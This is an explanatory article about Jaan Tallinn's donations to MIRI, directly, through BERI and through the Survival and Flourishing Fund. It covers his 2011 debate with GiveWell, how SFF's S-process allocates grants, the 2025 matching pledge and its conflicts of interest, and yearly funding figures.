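# Jaan Tallinn's funding of MIRI, directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

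## Who Tallinn and MIRI are, and why he funded it

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor. Since about 2009 he has given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger of machines more intelligent than people. He ran a video-game company before he became a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and then of Skype, the internet telephone service, which eBay bought in 2005. He invested part of his fortune in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. He also co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with threats to human survival, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

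MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and took its present name in 2013. Its best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist. When Tallinn started giving, SIAI did research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would not wipe out humanity in pursuit of its goals, and held a public conference, the Singularity Summit. It continued technical work on aligning AI with human aims under its new name. More recently, MIRI has shifted its attention to the public and governments, and it now presses for an international treaty on AI.

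Tallinn first gave to MIRI in his own name. Later he also gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity he funded that made grants to MIRI, and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects and evaluates applications so that donors, chiefly Tallinn, can decide where to give.

### How he came to the subject

Tallinn came to SIAI by reading Yudkowsky's work. Popular Science's Winter 2018 profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, gives the fullest account. In 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that machines surpassing the human intellect would end human civilisation within thirty years. Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 other pieces, many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. Tallinn wrote a program to scrape them, put them in order and format them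 for his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the Manifold podcast in April 2026 that the program also cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying.

The argument from recursive self-improvement persuaded Tallinn. He traces it to I. J. Good in 1965, and Yudkowsky's posts made it clear to him. Designing an AI takes intelligence, so a machine that is better at it than its makers can design a better machine, which can then do the same, probably faster. If this loop runs quickly enough, people lose the ability to correct or stop it before they understand what is happening. In 2018 Tallinn still thought this was a real possibility. He gave the example of a laboratory accident in which a system that is learning how to learn suddenly becomes good at it and nobody can turn it off.

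After finishing the essays, Tallinn wrote to Yudkowsky that preparing for AI beyond human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky told Popular Science that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details". Afterwards, Tallinn wrote SIAI a cheque for $5,000.

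By his own account, Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009 and has known DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis only since about 2011. These dates count against Kahn's (2020) claim in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a profile for Fortune, that Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind first raised his concern.

There was also very little else to fund when Tallinn took up AI safety. A reader commenting on *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025) asked why a European spends so much of his money in the United States. Tallinn cited better options there and "some path-dependency", because when he started, almost everybody who knew anything about AI safety lived in the Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford.

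### The 2011 exchange with GiveWell

Tallinn gave his reasons at greatest length to a sceptic, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell to assess SIAI, and on 10 May 2011 Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, questioned Tallinn by phone. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until 24 June, and the whole exchange became public as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. The notes of the call are a paraphrase that both men edited. The emails are better evidence of how firmly Tallinn held a view because they are in the men's own words.

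Karnofsky began with SIAI's output, and Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. SIAI had brought the problem to his own attention, and AI developers he talked to were not always aware of it. He would have liked to see more tools, such as "tripwires", mechanisms that an AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. He granted that SIAI seemed to have enough funding for its current work, and thought the question for any further funding was how to scale up the search for answers.

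This is a surprisingly weak endorsement from a major donor. SIAI had already pointed out the problem, so a new gift could not pay for that. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this point when *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* appeared there in 2011, arguing that if better tools would one day outdo SIAI at its own research, then identifying the problem was 99% of its value, and that part was finished. Tallinn's case for continued funding therefore had to rest on research he did not know well and on the size of the danger.

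Tallinn put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a machine with general rather than specialised ability. Karnofsky had compared SIAI's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that this was not an ordinary engineering project meant to contribute to the economy. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom starting too early is still much better than doing nothing.

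#### Would the work matter by the time AGI arrived?

Karnofsky's main worry was that later developments would make whatever SIAI worked out with the tools of 2011 irrelevant. He argued that in any given field, a team of people and computers will surpass unaided humans before a computer does so alone. Such teams would probably develop far better ways of thinking about AI, or gain control of some very powerful technology, before any machine took off by itself.

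Tallinn accepted that this was possible but disagreed about how likely it was. Even allowing for it, he saw a double-digit probability of a "hard takeoff" this century, meaning a rise in machine ability too fast for people to react to. In June he added that narrow AI (systems good at particular tasks) had a "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" chance of preventing AGI altogether, and that he gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. Karnofsky did not think the last figure was unreasonable, but it did not change his mind, because by "far in the future" he meant far in technology, with many revolutionary narrow systems still to come first.

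Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof. Tallinn thought a plausible chance that SIAI's work would be relevant was enough, given the stakes, and that anyone who dismissed SIAI needed a concrete story of how some other team would supersede it. Karnofsky thought SIAI's usefulness depended on a long series of questionable assumptions. Neither tried to estimate how much an extra dollar to SIAI would lower the risk, which is what a donor would most want to know.

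#### An AI that only answers questions

Most of the emails concern a narrower point, whether an AGI that worked like Google Maps would be safe. It would answer a user's question by displaying the action that best served the user's purpose, but it would never act itself. Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. It would predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, score each outcome against what the user wants, and report the action with the highest score. He saw nothing in this loop that would make the program try to seize resources or rewrite itself. He thought an owner with good intentions could use it safely without any Friendliness research. It would be very dangerous in the hands of a greedy owner, but such an owner would not bother with that research anyway.

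Tallinn had several answers, which he worked out over six weeks:

- The prediction step hides the difficulty. A predictor that strong would contain parts that pursue goals of their own, such as finding the answer to a very hard question. Tallinn wanted to know what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects.
- Turning the adviser into an agent is easy. A trivial "master" program could keep asking the predictor for the best next step and carry it out. His example was a program that asks which packets to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.
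- Developers would ask the machine to improve its own code, since programming teams always want more programming talent, and rivalry between teams would add to the pressure.

None of these arguments persuaded Karnofsky. People predict the results of actions without performing them, and he saw no reason why a computer could not do the same. He thought sensible owners would not connect the machine to anything until they were very confident it was safe. He also thought an owner in a hurry would ask for superweapons or medical advances before self-improvement, and that the machine might struggle to improve a method of prediction that evolution had refined over millions of years. Tallinn countered that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking.

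Tallinn conceded that if somebody built a powerful question-answering machine, Friendliness research "would probably not help much" from then on. Its value would be in raising the chance that somebody built a Friendly AI first.

By 24 June Tallinn thought he had found the crux of their disagreement. As he restated it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no side effects, and would never be used to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10% because there were too many "ands", and probably less than 1% once he had weighed other evidence. He wrote that this difference alone was enough to explain why they valued SIAI so differently.

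Karnofsky's last substantive email suggests that it was not. He answered that he gave only a small probability to the Google Maps scenario, which Tallinn had spent six weeks arguing against. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would make SIAI's work moot, and he saw another strong possibility that everyone had "the whole framework wrong".

Tallinn's guess about how developers would behave matches his own later description of the industry. He told Hsu in 2026 that AI companies use one generation of models to write the software for training the next, and that competition creates explicit demand for this inside the companies. Karnofsky had also expected some of this, writing in 2011 that teams would use a budding AGI in whatever ways were clearly safe. He and Tallinn disagreed about how careful the teams would be.

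#### The bomb and the bomb squad

Tallinn said on the call that working on AI safety was like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may do better to work on something else.

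Tallinn replied that intelligence is plainly explosive. Human intelligence had transformed the planet within 100,000 years, and he could not imagine creating minds as far above ours as ours are above an insect's without the world changing completely. He concluded that the burden of proof was on those who said SIAI's activities could not be useful.

This does not answer Amodei's point. Superhuman AI might well transform the world, but a particular research programme in 2011 might still do nothing to make the change safer, or might make it more dangerous. Tallinn has since moved towards this view. In his conversation with Hsu he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is easier to be sure of having an effect than of having a good one, and that much of the safety community's technical research had helped make AI more capable. Transformer's *Book Review*, an article about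 Yudkowsky's latest book, makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky himself, linking him to Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind, which helped start the race he had warned against.

#### The team

Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate SIAI's staff. He liked some of their writing but saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect. As a test, he suggested that if they had unique insight into AI, they should be able to produce something commercially viable along the way, perhaps in speech recognition or translation. Tallinn thought this was like demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. He said he had programmed computers for most of his life and could confirm from his dealings with SIAI that its people were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He added that the world needed many more such groups and that he knew of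 between two and five.

That is the testimony of one donor, a good judge of programmers who had said on the same call that he did not know the research well. In 2018 he described how he had judged SIAI's arguments. He said programming teaches a person what it means for a thought to be fully specified, so he would check whether a machine could in principle follow an argument or whether it was only a string of metaphors. He said the habit had helped with "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute". This is a sensible way to test an argument, but it is less useful for judging whether the people who make the argument can solve the problem it describes.

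### Karnofsky's 2012 criticism

A year later Karnofsky drew on the exchange with Tallinn to explain on LessWrong why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend SIAI. He had three objections to its ideas. First, he argued that an AGI built to maximise a supposedly "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, because a small error anywhere in the theory could be catastrophic and nobody could test the theory first. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90%. Second, repeating his Google Maps argument, he said SIAI had neglected the difference between a "tool", which calculates and reports, and an "agent", which calculates and acts. Third, he argued that SIAI's picture of the future required so many specific things to happen that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI had an over 90% chance of being irrelevant or unimportant.

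He criticised the organisation itself more strongly. He saw no achievements showing that its staff were suited to the task, no clear measures for holding itself to account, and too little interest in engaging with its critics. He also rejected the argument, which he often heard from supporters, that SIAI's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation.

Tallinn's argument was somewhat different, because he claimed a large probability of disaster and a real possibility that SIAI's work would matter. One can dispute both claims without getting into puzzles about tiny probabilities. Karnofsky complained that he could find no on-the-record statement from Peter Thiel or Ray Kurzweil, SIAI's two most famous supporters, endorsing its specific views. Tallinn, by contrast, had defended those views in private for six weeks and then agreed to let Karnofsky publish the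 exchange.

SIAI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and said that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing, and that he was working on both. Karnofsky counted this in SIAI's favour. By September 2012 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had each posted a response. Karnofsky did not think the cause itself was a poor one. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other groups rather than support SIAI merely because it was the only one working on the problem.

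### What he has said since

Tallinn did more or less the opposite, and gave to SIAI and to the other groups as they appeared. In a 2018 interview in San Francisco, he said that his strategy for about ten years had been to cultivate diversity. When smart people who shared his concern wanted to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), he gave them seed money. If they stayed, grew and became productive, he gave more. By then he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. Almost all were nonprofits, because he thought an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world will not be great at either.

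His beliefs had spread out in the same way. He missed the time when there was "one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong". As more people entered the field, he looked for errors in their arguments and assigned some probability to the arguments in which he found none. One such argument was that deep learning, the method behind current AI, might produce systems at or above human level that still could not understand themselves. In that case there would be no sudden takeoff in a laboratory, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet. On this view, SIAI's original scenario was one danger among several, and it made sense to fund people working on the others.

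He had also decided in 2017 to give faster. He explained, half joking, that the human economy would quite likely not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money became meaningless. He had gone to BERI for help in becoming something like an institution. This explains why his giving grew, but not why any particular share of it should have gone to MIRI.

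MIRI meanwhile changed its line of work. Its president, Nate Soares, had long written about technical subjects such as how machines might learn human values. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI described the book and its publicity as something it had never tried before, and announced more experiments of that kind.

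Tallinn appears to have made no public assessment of this turn. He came closest in the interview with Hsu, when a second interviewer asked him about MIRI's push for a treaty and which approach he thought best. He answered that treaties would be easier to create if people around the world understood how much trouble the AI race had put them in, and he did not discuss MIRI. He was warmer about Yudkowsky, who he said "continues to have my respect" and whom he had never seen be completely off base. That is a judgement of Yudkowsky's thinking and does not extend to whether MIRI spends money well.

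Other signs are weaker still. The endorsements for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* include one from Huw Price, who founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn, and none from Tallinn, but people decline to write blurbs for many reasons. *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, December 2026) reported his call for a moratorium on further training of AI models. That would be consistent with MIRI's treaty, but a donor can share a charity's politics and still think little of its work. SFF's grants to MIRI don't establish his motives either, because other people's evaluations help determine the grants.

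## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because its donors make the final decisions. It says it began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million that BERI made from Tallinn's donations. BERI planned to stop distributing his donations to charities itself, and Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded BERI, oversaw the handover. Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design the S-process, which SFF uses in its grant rounds. He had earlier been a research fellow at MIRI, one of SFF's applicants.

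The first round, at the end of 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Tallinn has been the main Funder since then, and often the only one. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in the main round of 2026.

### From application to recommendation

An applicant fills in one form, which is both an application to the next round and a request for a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, called Speculators, can approve these quick grants, sometimes within a week. Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses the Speculators, and the money is Tallinn's. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the round. Without one, an application gets in only if a Recommender adds it by hand, which is rare. According to SFF's rules for 2026, more than 95% of the applications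 evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

Speculators' budgets average around $500,000 and grow or shrink depending on how the Recommenders later value their grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and commits $50,000 of it to a charity. Suppose the Recommenders' figures make that grant as valuable as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's best dollar, and the amount Tallinn sets aside to top up budgets is three times the total value of such grants. Alice then gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to recommend next time. This rewards Speculators for finding good applicants early, but also for backing those the Recommenders already like.

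SFF subtracts the Speculation Grant from whatever the round recommends. If a charity has already received a $30,000 Speculation Grant and the round recommends $100,000, it gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the charity keeps its $30,000 and gets nothing more. Adding Speculation Grants to the published recommendations therefore usually counts the same money twice.

SFF and the Funder together draw up the list of possible Recommenders. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each application they consider, they enter a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. In 2021 a Recommender drew the curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the point at which another dollar would do no good, and how the curve bent in between. The Recommenders discuss the applications over several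 meetings and revise their curves until the end of the last one. Tallinn also fills in a curve for each Recommender, showing how valuable he thinks it is to let that Recommender direct another dollar.

The software then hands out the budget in small steps. At each step it uses Tallinn's curves to pick a Recommender and gives the money to the charity where that Recommender sees the most value, given what the charity has already received.

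In an invented example of the effect, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, evaluate three charities. The Funder has $200,000 and trusts them equally, so they take turns allocating $50,000 at a time (the real steps in 2021 were $1,000). The numbers are the value each Recommender assigns to a charity's first, second and third $50,000.

| Charity | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 4, 1 |
| Birch | 8, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 1 |
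| Cedar | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

Ana goes first and chooses Alder, where she values a payment at 10. Ben chooses Cedar, where he values a payment at 9. Ana then chooses Birch, which she values at 8, because a second payment to Alder is worth only 6 to her. Ben chooses Cedar again, valuing the second payment at 6. Alder and Birch receive $50,000 each and Cedar receives $100,000, although Ana thinks Cedar is worthless. If the Funder had trusted Ben less and given him only one of the four turns, Cedar would have received $50,000.

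Ben gives Alder nothing, even though he rated its first $50,000 at 7, because Ana had already funded that part and he valued funding the next part less than funding Cedar. So a zero in SFF's published tables can mean that a Recommender saw no value in a charity, or that they would have funded it if another Recommender hadn't done so first.

Tallinn does not have to follow the results of this process. In 2025 he could adjust the final amounts, and a Funder may always make grants that the S-process did not support. SFF then publishes the recommendations and warns that some may not become grants if they prove too difficult to arrange. Readers cannot tell from the published figures whether he changed any particular amount.

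### Mowshowitz's criticisms

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of six Recommenders in the second round of 2021, wrote a long account of that round, which distributed $9.6 million. He complained mostly about the system and thought his colleagues had worked hard and had not tried to game it.

One was that a single enthusiast could fund something the rest of the group thought harmful. In the example above, Cedar would get the same amount if Ana thought it dangerous rather than useless. Mowshowitz strongly objected to one grant in his round, to a project of the AI Objectives Institute, but could only try to talk the others out of it. Recommenders could at first veto a grant's appearance on the public list, but not the payment itself. They agreed unanimously to give up this veto, because anyone who didn't use it would seem to be endorsing the grant. Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter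 negative numbers. He also wanted the process to start by funding the charities that most Recommenders would fund, so that nobody would be tempted to hold back and let a colleague pay for a shared favourite.

He also thought the process rewarded applicants for asking for too much. By default, the software assumed that the value of each additional dollar to a charity fell steadily, reaching zero at the last dollar it could use. A charity that could use only $200,000 would therefore tend to get less than that. If it could tell a plausible story about spending $400,000, it had a good chance of getting its $200,000 and possibly much more.

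His most serious complaint was that recommenders had too little time. They gave some applicants six- and seven-figure sums after very little investigation, relying on reputations and on what people they knew had told them, which helped insiders. This matters for MIRI because almost everyone SFF might ask to evaluate AI safety work already has an opinion of the organization, good or bad.

Some Recommenders thought that ALLFED, an applicant that plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, had used an invalid method to estimate the annual probability of such a war, and they had begun to doubt its honesty. ALLFED replied that its source had already allowed for the decades without a nuclear war and that a further correction would count them twice. It revised the estimate anyway after several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz, who said he no longer worried about its good faith. They spoke after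 the round, when the doubt had probably already cost ALLFED money, which rather supports his point about time.

SFF's later rounds partly address his objections, though he may not have prompted the changes. By 2025, a Recommender could publicly disown a recommendation, which then appeared with an asterisk, and SFF had added a simulated Recommender to represent the average view. A Recommender still could not block a grant. SFF says it prefers to fund what excites at least one Recommender over what everyone finds acceptable.

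### MIRI's $1,607,000 in 2025

In the 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI's general support. The twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, which had the broadest aims. Three were in the Freedom Track, which had a particular interest in preventing AI from concentrating authority, and three were in the Fairness Track, which had an interest in using AI to help people who have little power. A simulated Recommender, called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, used an average of all the Recommenders' curves, giving each person equal influence. The figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

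| Who recommended it | To MIRI | To all applicants | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $46,000 | $14.97 million | 0.3% |
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 | $13.99 million | 11.2% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $1.80 million | 0% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 | $3.58 million | 0% |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $34.33 million | 4.7% |

Three Recommenders therefore account for 97% of the recommendation: Mowshowitz, the technology ethicist Nell Watson and a third who chose to remain anonymous. SFF does not publish how much came from each, but it allows Recommenders to publish their own figures.

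The word "Freedom" in the table describes the evaluators much more than MIRI's project. SFF warns that Recommenders crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions became less meaningful, and its totals support this. Applications aimed at freedom, including those also aimed at fairness, received $11.82 million in total. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders gave out $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that must have gone to applications without that aim.

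SFF had also expected the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but each Freedom Track Recommender ended up with about $4.7 million to give, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. Tallinn's curves help determine those amounts, so MIRI's recommendation was probably large partly because he deferred heavily to people who happened to favour it.

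The other evaluators' views are less clear. The Main Track's $46,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender's zero may reflect indifference. They may also have the same explanation as Ben's zero for Alder, since every evaluator placed less value on giving MIRI another dollar once the Freedom Track had put in $1.5 million. No Recommender publicly disowned the grant, although at least two did so for a grant to another applicant, Ovelle Bio.

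SFF also simulated how the same Recommenders would have allocated more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists MIRI as the receiving charity in a row that gains only $30,000 if the round has an extra $5 million, and $160,000 if it has an extra $15 million. If that row is for MIRI itself, which seems likely, the round had already given MIRI nearly everything its supporters thought it could use well compared with other applicants.

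#### How much of it was a promise

According to the announcement, the $1,607,000 consisted of a $215,000 Speculation Grant and a $1,392,000 Matching Pledge. Under the pledge, Tallinn would give MIRI one dollar for each dollar it raised from outside donors by 31 December 2025, the earliest deadline MIRI could choose.

SFF's cumulative list of grants now marks the whole $1,607,000 as matching, probably because MIRI's $215,000 Speculation Grant was also conditional. The announcement mentions $0.88 million in Speculation Grants that SFF had already awarded but would pay out only if the recipients met matching requirements. The cumulative list shows a larger matching sum than the announcement for only three organisations, MIRI, Palisade Research and Lightcone Infrastructure. The increases total $560,000, and none exceeds the organisation's Speculation Grant. To collect everything, MIRI had to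 raise $1,607,000 if its Speculation Grant was conditional, or $1,392,000 if it was not.

Asking for a pledge also made an applicant more likely to get money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes the calculation. The software first calculates what each charity would receive without matching, and the value of that sum according to the Recommenders' curves. It then calculates the expected value including the outside donations that the pledge should bring in. The second value divided by the first is the charity's "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every Recommender's curve for that charity by this number and reruns the whole allocation.

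For example, a charity's first dollar might have a value of 1, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $400,000. Without matching, the charity would receive $100,000, with a total value of 87,500. If a one-to-one pledge brings in another $100,000 from outside, the combined $200,000 has a value of 150,000. Dividing 150,000 by 87,500 gives a multiplier of about 1.7, so the charity competes as if every Recommender valued it about 70% more. A charity that asks for a grant without matching has a multiplier of 1.

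SFF has not published MIRI's multiplier, so readers cannot tell how much smaller an unconditional grant would have been. Comparing MIRI's $1,607,000 with another charity's unconditional grant is misleading because the pledge raised MIRI's evaluation and the money depended on other donors.

The boost makes sense if pledges attract new donations, but SFF's conditions don't require this. A donation counts if it reaches the charity between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor had already promised it or had never heard of the pledge. Foundations and other large donors qualify, though Tallinn and organisations he funds do not. Some of the donations that trigger a payment would surely have arrived anyway.

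### The MIRI executives among the Recommenders

Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025 were Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, who had both held those MIRI posts since 2023. They therefore helped distribute the money in a round that included a $1.6 million recommendation for MIRI.

According to Mowshowitz, the 2021 Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and then voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion, and could not give it any money. This rule kept Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which he would happily have done. The 2025 announcement includes no such rule and does not list who had to stand aside.

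Even without such a rule, Bourgon and Soares could have directed no more to MIRI than the Main Track's $46,000, which is under 3% of the total. If the 2021 rule still applied, they gave it nothing.

Bourgon and Soares could have helped MIRI in less direct ways. The other Recommenders were their colleagues for the round and could ask them about MIRI. Also, because Recommenders allocated money in turns, when Bourgon or Soares funded a charity that a Freedom Track Recommender liked too, that Recommender had more left for MIRI. This would happen even if both men behaved perfectly, and there is no sign that either tried to exploit it.

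Soares and Yudkowsky both appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of Speculators from February 2025, and SFF does not say who approved MIRI's $215,000 Speculation Grant. If a Speculator is also a Recommender, SFF excludes that person's own curves when it values the grants they made. This rule prevents Speculators from evaluating their own grants, but it does not bar them from making a grant to their employer.

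SFF chooses Recommenders together with the Funder, so Tallinn was presumably content for MIRI's two most senior managers to direct some of his money. That suggests he trusted their judgement of other organisations, but it is only indirect evidence of what he thought of MIRI.

### Grants without applications

Since 2024, Tallinn has also been able to give through SFF's *initiative committee*, without applications or Recommenders. The committee consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers Critch and Eric Rogstad, and between two and five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. It looks for recipients itself and discourages requests, though people can leave it a message.

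The committee's 2024 grants range from $16,000 for a scholar of AI governance to $4 million for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. None went to MIRI, but this is weak evidence of Tallinn's opinion of MIRI, because MIRI could apply to the ordinary rounds and the committee exists partly to reach people who haven't applied.

The list also includes an unconditional gift of $200,000 to Mowshowitz. He was a Freedom Track Recommender that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and again in 2025, when that track recommended nearly all of MIRI's money. His criticisms of the process came well before the gift, but at least one of the three people most responsible for recommending MIRI had recently received a large sum from the donor he was advising.

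## How much MIRI received, year by year

Tallinn is the named source of $2,484,000 in general support for MIRI through SFF's rounds between 2020 and 2025. Almost two-thirds of that is the 2025 matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by raising money elsewhere. MIRI also received $1,101,000 from BERI, most of it probably Tallinn's money. Only one of the gifts he made in his own name has a definite amount, the $5,000 cheque he wrote after meeting Yudkowsky in 2009.

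The amounts below are for SIAI's or MIRI's own work, not for separate projects whose money MIRI holds. SFF's grants appear under the year of the round, though the money may have arrived later.

| Year | Route | Amount | Tallinn's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Cheque from Tallinn | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2010–11 | Match offered jointly with Edwin Evans | Up to $125,000 | Unknown |
| 2011–19 | Other gifts in his own name | Unknown | Unknown |
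| 2017 | BERI, two grants | $200,000 | Unknown, possibly all |
| 2019 | BERI | $600,000 | Probably all |
| Date unknown, by November 2021 | BERI | $301,000 | Unknown, possibly all |
| 2020 | SFF, two rounds | $883,000 | $823,000 |
| 2021–23 | SFF | None | None |
| 2024 | SFF | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| 2025 | SFF, Matching Pledge | Up to $1,607,000 | Up to $1,607,000 |
| 2026 | SFF, Main Round | None | None |

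### Gifts in his own name

The first large sum connected with Tallinn is a matching offer that ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. He and Edwin Evans, a co-founder of Linc Global, promised to match donations to SIAI dollar for dollar, up to $125,000 between them, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. How they divided the cost is unknown.

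Donors also may not have given enough to use up the offer. Timelines records that an earlier challenge, in which Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000, reached its limit, but it gives no result for Tallinn and Evans's challenge.

By mid-2011, a LessWrong post had called Tallinn a "major SIAI donor", which the match alone could explain. Fortune (2020) confirms that he had given to MIRI but does not state the amount. MIRI's tax returns are unlikely to show how much he gave, because American charities may remove donors' names from the public copies.

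As of November 2021, MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, credited Tallinn with $1,085,447 in total, including anything he gave before 2015. If the list is complete, his direct gifts up to then came to at most that amount, and probably much less, because the figure seems to include money he gave through SFF.

### Grants through BERI

Three of BERI's grants to MIRI have dates. Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $100,000 in September 2017, one of the BERI programme's first two grants, and another $100,000 that December, during MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser. MIRI (2019) announced a further $600,000 in April 2019.

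That makes $800,000, which leaves $301,000 of MIRI's figure for BERI unexplained. MIRI's total for BERI has not changed since November 2021, so the remaining money had arrived by then. Some of it may date from 2018. When MIRI announced the $600,000, it said BERI was already among its largest funders of the past few years, which seems unlikely if BERI had given only $200,000.

Tallinn's share of this money depends on the grant. He gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, too late to pay for the September grant. The other income that Timelines lists for BERI before September is an unlikely source. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, had given $403,890, but for BERI's core staff and its work with a research centre at Berkeley. Tallinn may have made an earlier gift, or somebody else may have paid for the grant.

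The source of the December grant is also uncertain. The grant came in the same month as Tallinn's $5 million, but BERI received two unrestricted $100,000 donations from other people that month, either of which would have covered it.

The case for attributing the $600,000 to Tallinn is much stronger. By 2019 BERI had his $5 million for this kind of grant-making, and when it handed over its grants to charities later that year, it described them as coming from his donations. BERI's overall income is a poor basis for estimating his share. According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI had received more than $7 million from him by July 2022, out of roughly $17 million. But that total includes money given for other purposes, and $1.6 million from SFF, which began only as BERI was giving up such grants.

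So between $600,000 and $1,101,000 of BERI's money for MIRI was probably his.

### Grants through SFF

SFF made its first grants for MIRI's general support in 2020. In the first round that year, $280,000 came from Tallinn, $20,000 from SFF's own fund, and $40,000 from Jed McCaleb, who developed the cryptocurrency systems Ripple and Stellar. SFF's fund began with Tallinn's donations to BERI, so the $20,000 probably came from him indirectly. In the second round, Tallinn was the only donor and gave $543,000.

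The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no general support for MIRI from 2021 to 2023. It lists only successful applications, so MIRI may not have applied in those years. The $54,000 in 2024 consisted of a $40,000 Speculation Grant and $14,000 that the round added. The 2025 pledge was about thirty times the 2024 total, and the 2026 Main Round included nothing for MIRI.

#### Money that MIRI received for other projects

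During the three years without general support, MIRI still received $946,000 from Tallinn as the receiving charity for AI Impacts, a research project on the future course of AI. These grants appear in a search of SFF's grants for MIRI's name, so a reader could wrongly conclude that he was funding MIRI steadily. Since 2024 MIRI has also received money for a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat.

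| Year of round | AI Impacts, from Tallinn | AI Impacts, from others | Eisenstat, from Tallinn | Eisenstat, from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0 | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2020 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2021 | $221,000 | $82,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 | $546,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2023 | $179,000 | $162,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2024 | $0 | $0 | $103,000 | $0 |
| 2025 | $0 | $0 | $593,000 | $0 |
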